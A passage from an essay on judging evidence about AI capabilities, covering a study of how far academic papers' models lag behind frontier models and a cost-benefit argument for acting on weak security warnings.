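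The biggest difference is that developers replace their models every few months. Evidence about aspirin accumulates because it is the same drug it was 50 years ago, but by the time an independent group has designed, run and published a study of an AI model, few people may still be using that model.

### The bias of slow studies

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in academic research lag behind the best public ones. They found 18,574 papers published between 2022 and early 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the best model in the paper with the best one available to the public at the time of testing. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150.

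The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, and that gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with a readable full text gave the date of the tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication.

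| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 points |
| 180 days | 10.45 points |
| 365 days | 3.83 points |

In the 746 usable papers that stated a date, the median gap was 3.52 points, so 10.45 may be too high. The first row is still informative because it roughly compares each paper's model with the best one available on the day the paper came out, when most people would first have seen the results.

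Many papers also generalize beyond the models they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the model in the study. In the grading scheme's terms, these papers turn an existence or frequency claim about one model into a transfer claim about all models.

Older models are usually weaker, so a reader who trusts only independent academic studies will probably underestimate what current models can do. Gringras and Salahshoor don't claim more than that, because they didn't rerun any of the studies and can't say how many conclusions would change with a newer model. They also found no sign that papers with negative conclusions used models that were further behind than papers with positive ones (a difference of −0.29 points, 95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20).

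A vendor can report on a model the day it comes out, but it chooses which successes to publish. An academic group has less reason to exaggerate a model's abilities, but it often describes a model that the vendor has already replaced. There is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel out. Under the grading scheme, an independent study keeps its grade for claims about the model it tested, but loses at least one level for transfer when a reader uses it to judge a newer model.

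Independent researchers could reduce the lag by preparing a test in advance and running it on each new model as it appears. Kapoor and colleagues ask developers to give outside evaluators access before release and legal protection for tests that might otherwise break the terms of service.

### Acting on weak evidence

A grade measures how well the evidence supports a claim. The right response also depends on what happens if the claim is true and on the downsides of responding.

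Suppose a warning has probability p of being right. If it is right, a precaution that costs C will prevent a loss of L. On average, the precaution is worth its cost if

p × L > C

If checking a company's servers costs $50,000 and could prevent a $5 million loss, the check is worthwhile when the warning has more than a 1% chance of being right. The grade helps the company estimate that chance but can't be converted directly into a probability. Very low confidence in a warning means the evidence is poor, but the company may have other reasons to think the danger is real.

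Carlini and colleagues provide a case of this kind. They report that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious type of vulnerability overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. They don't report how many engineers tried or how often they failed. Only Anthropic has confirmed the results, and its engineers are not typical amateurs. The case deserves a very low grade as evidence that ordinary people could do the same. But a company that installs security updates slowly would be unwise to wait for a randomised trial before speeding up.

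Mozilla already works this way. It assumes that an attacker with enough time could exploit any bug with the dangerous symptoms, and it fixes these bugs without waiting for proof. Its engineers would rather spend their time on repairs than work out which bugs are harmless.

Kapoor and colleagues also acted on a single case, in which an agent published one simple app. That is weak evidence of how often agents would succeed, but the researchers told Apple four weeks before they published the result, because people might soon use agents to flood the App Store with submissions. The warning took almost no effort and gave Apple time to prepare.

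Some precautions have larger downsides, and vendors may benefit from alarm. Stenberg described the launch of Mythos Preview as "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Fort worried that people who believed the work depended on a model they couldn't get might put off using the AI security tools they already had. If they had done so, taking the warning too literally would have made software less safe.

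Weak evidence therefore justifies cheap, reversible steps better than expensive or permanent ones, and guarding against an ability better than relying on it. A company that speeds up its updates because of an exaggerated report loses a little money, but one that dismisses its security reviewers because of the same report may not discover the mistake until someone breaks in.
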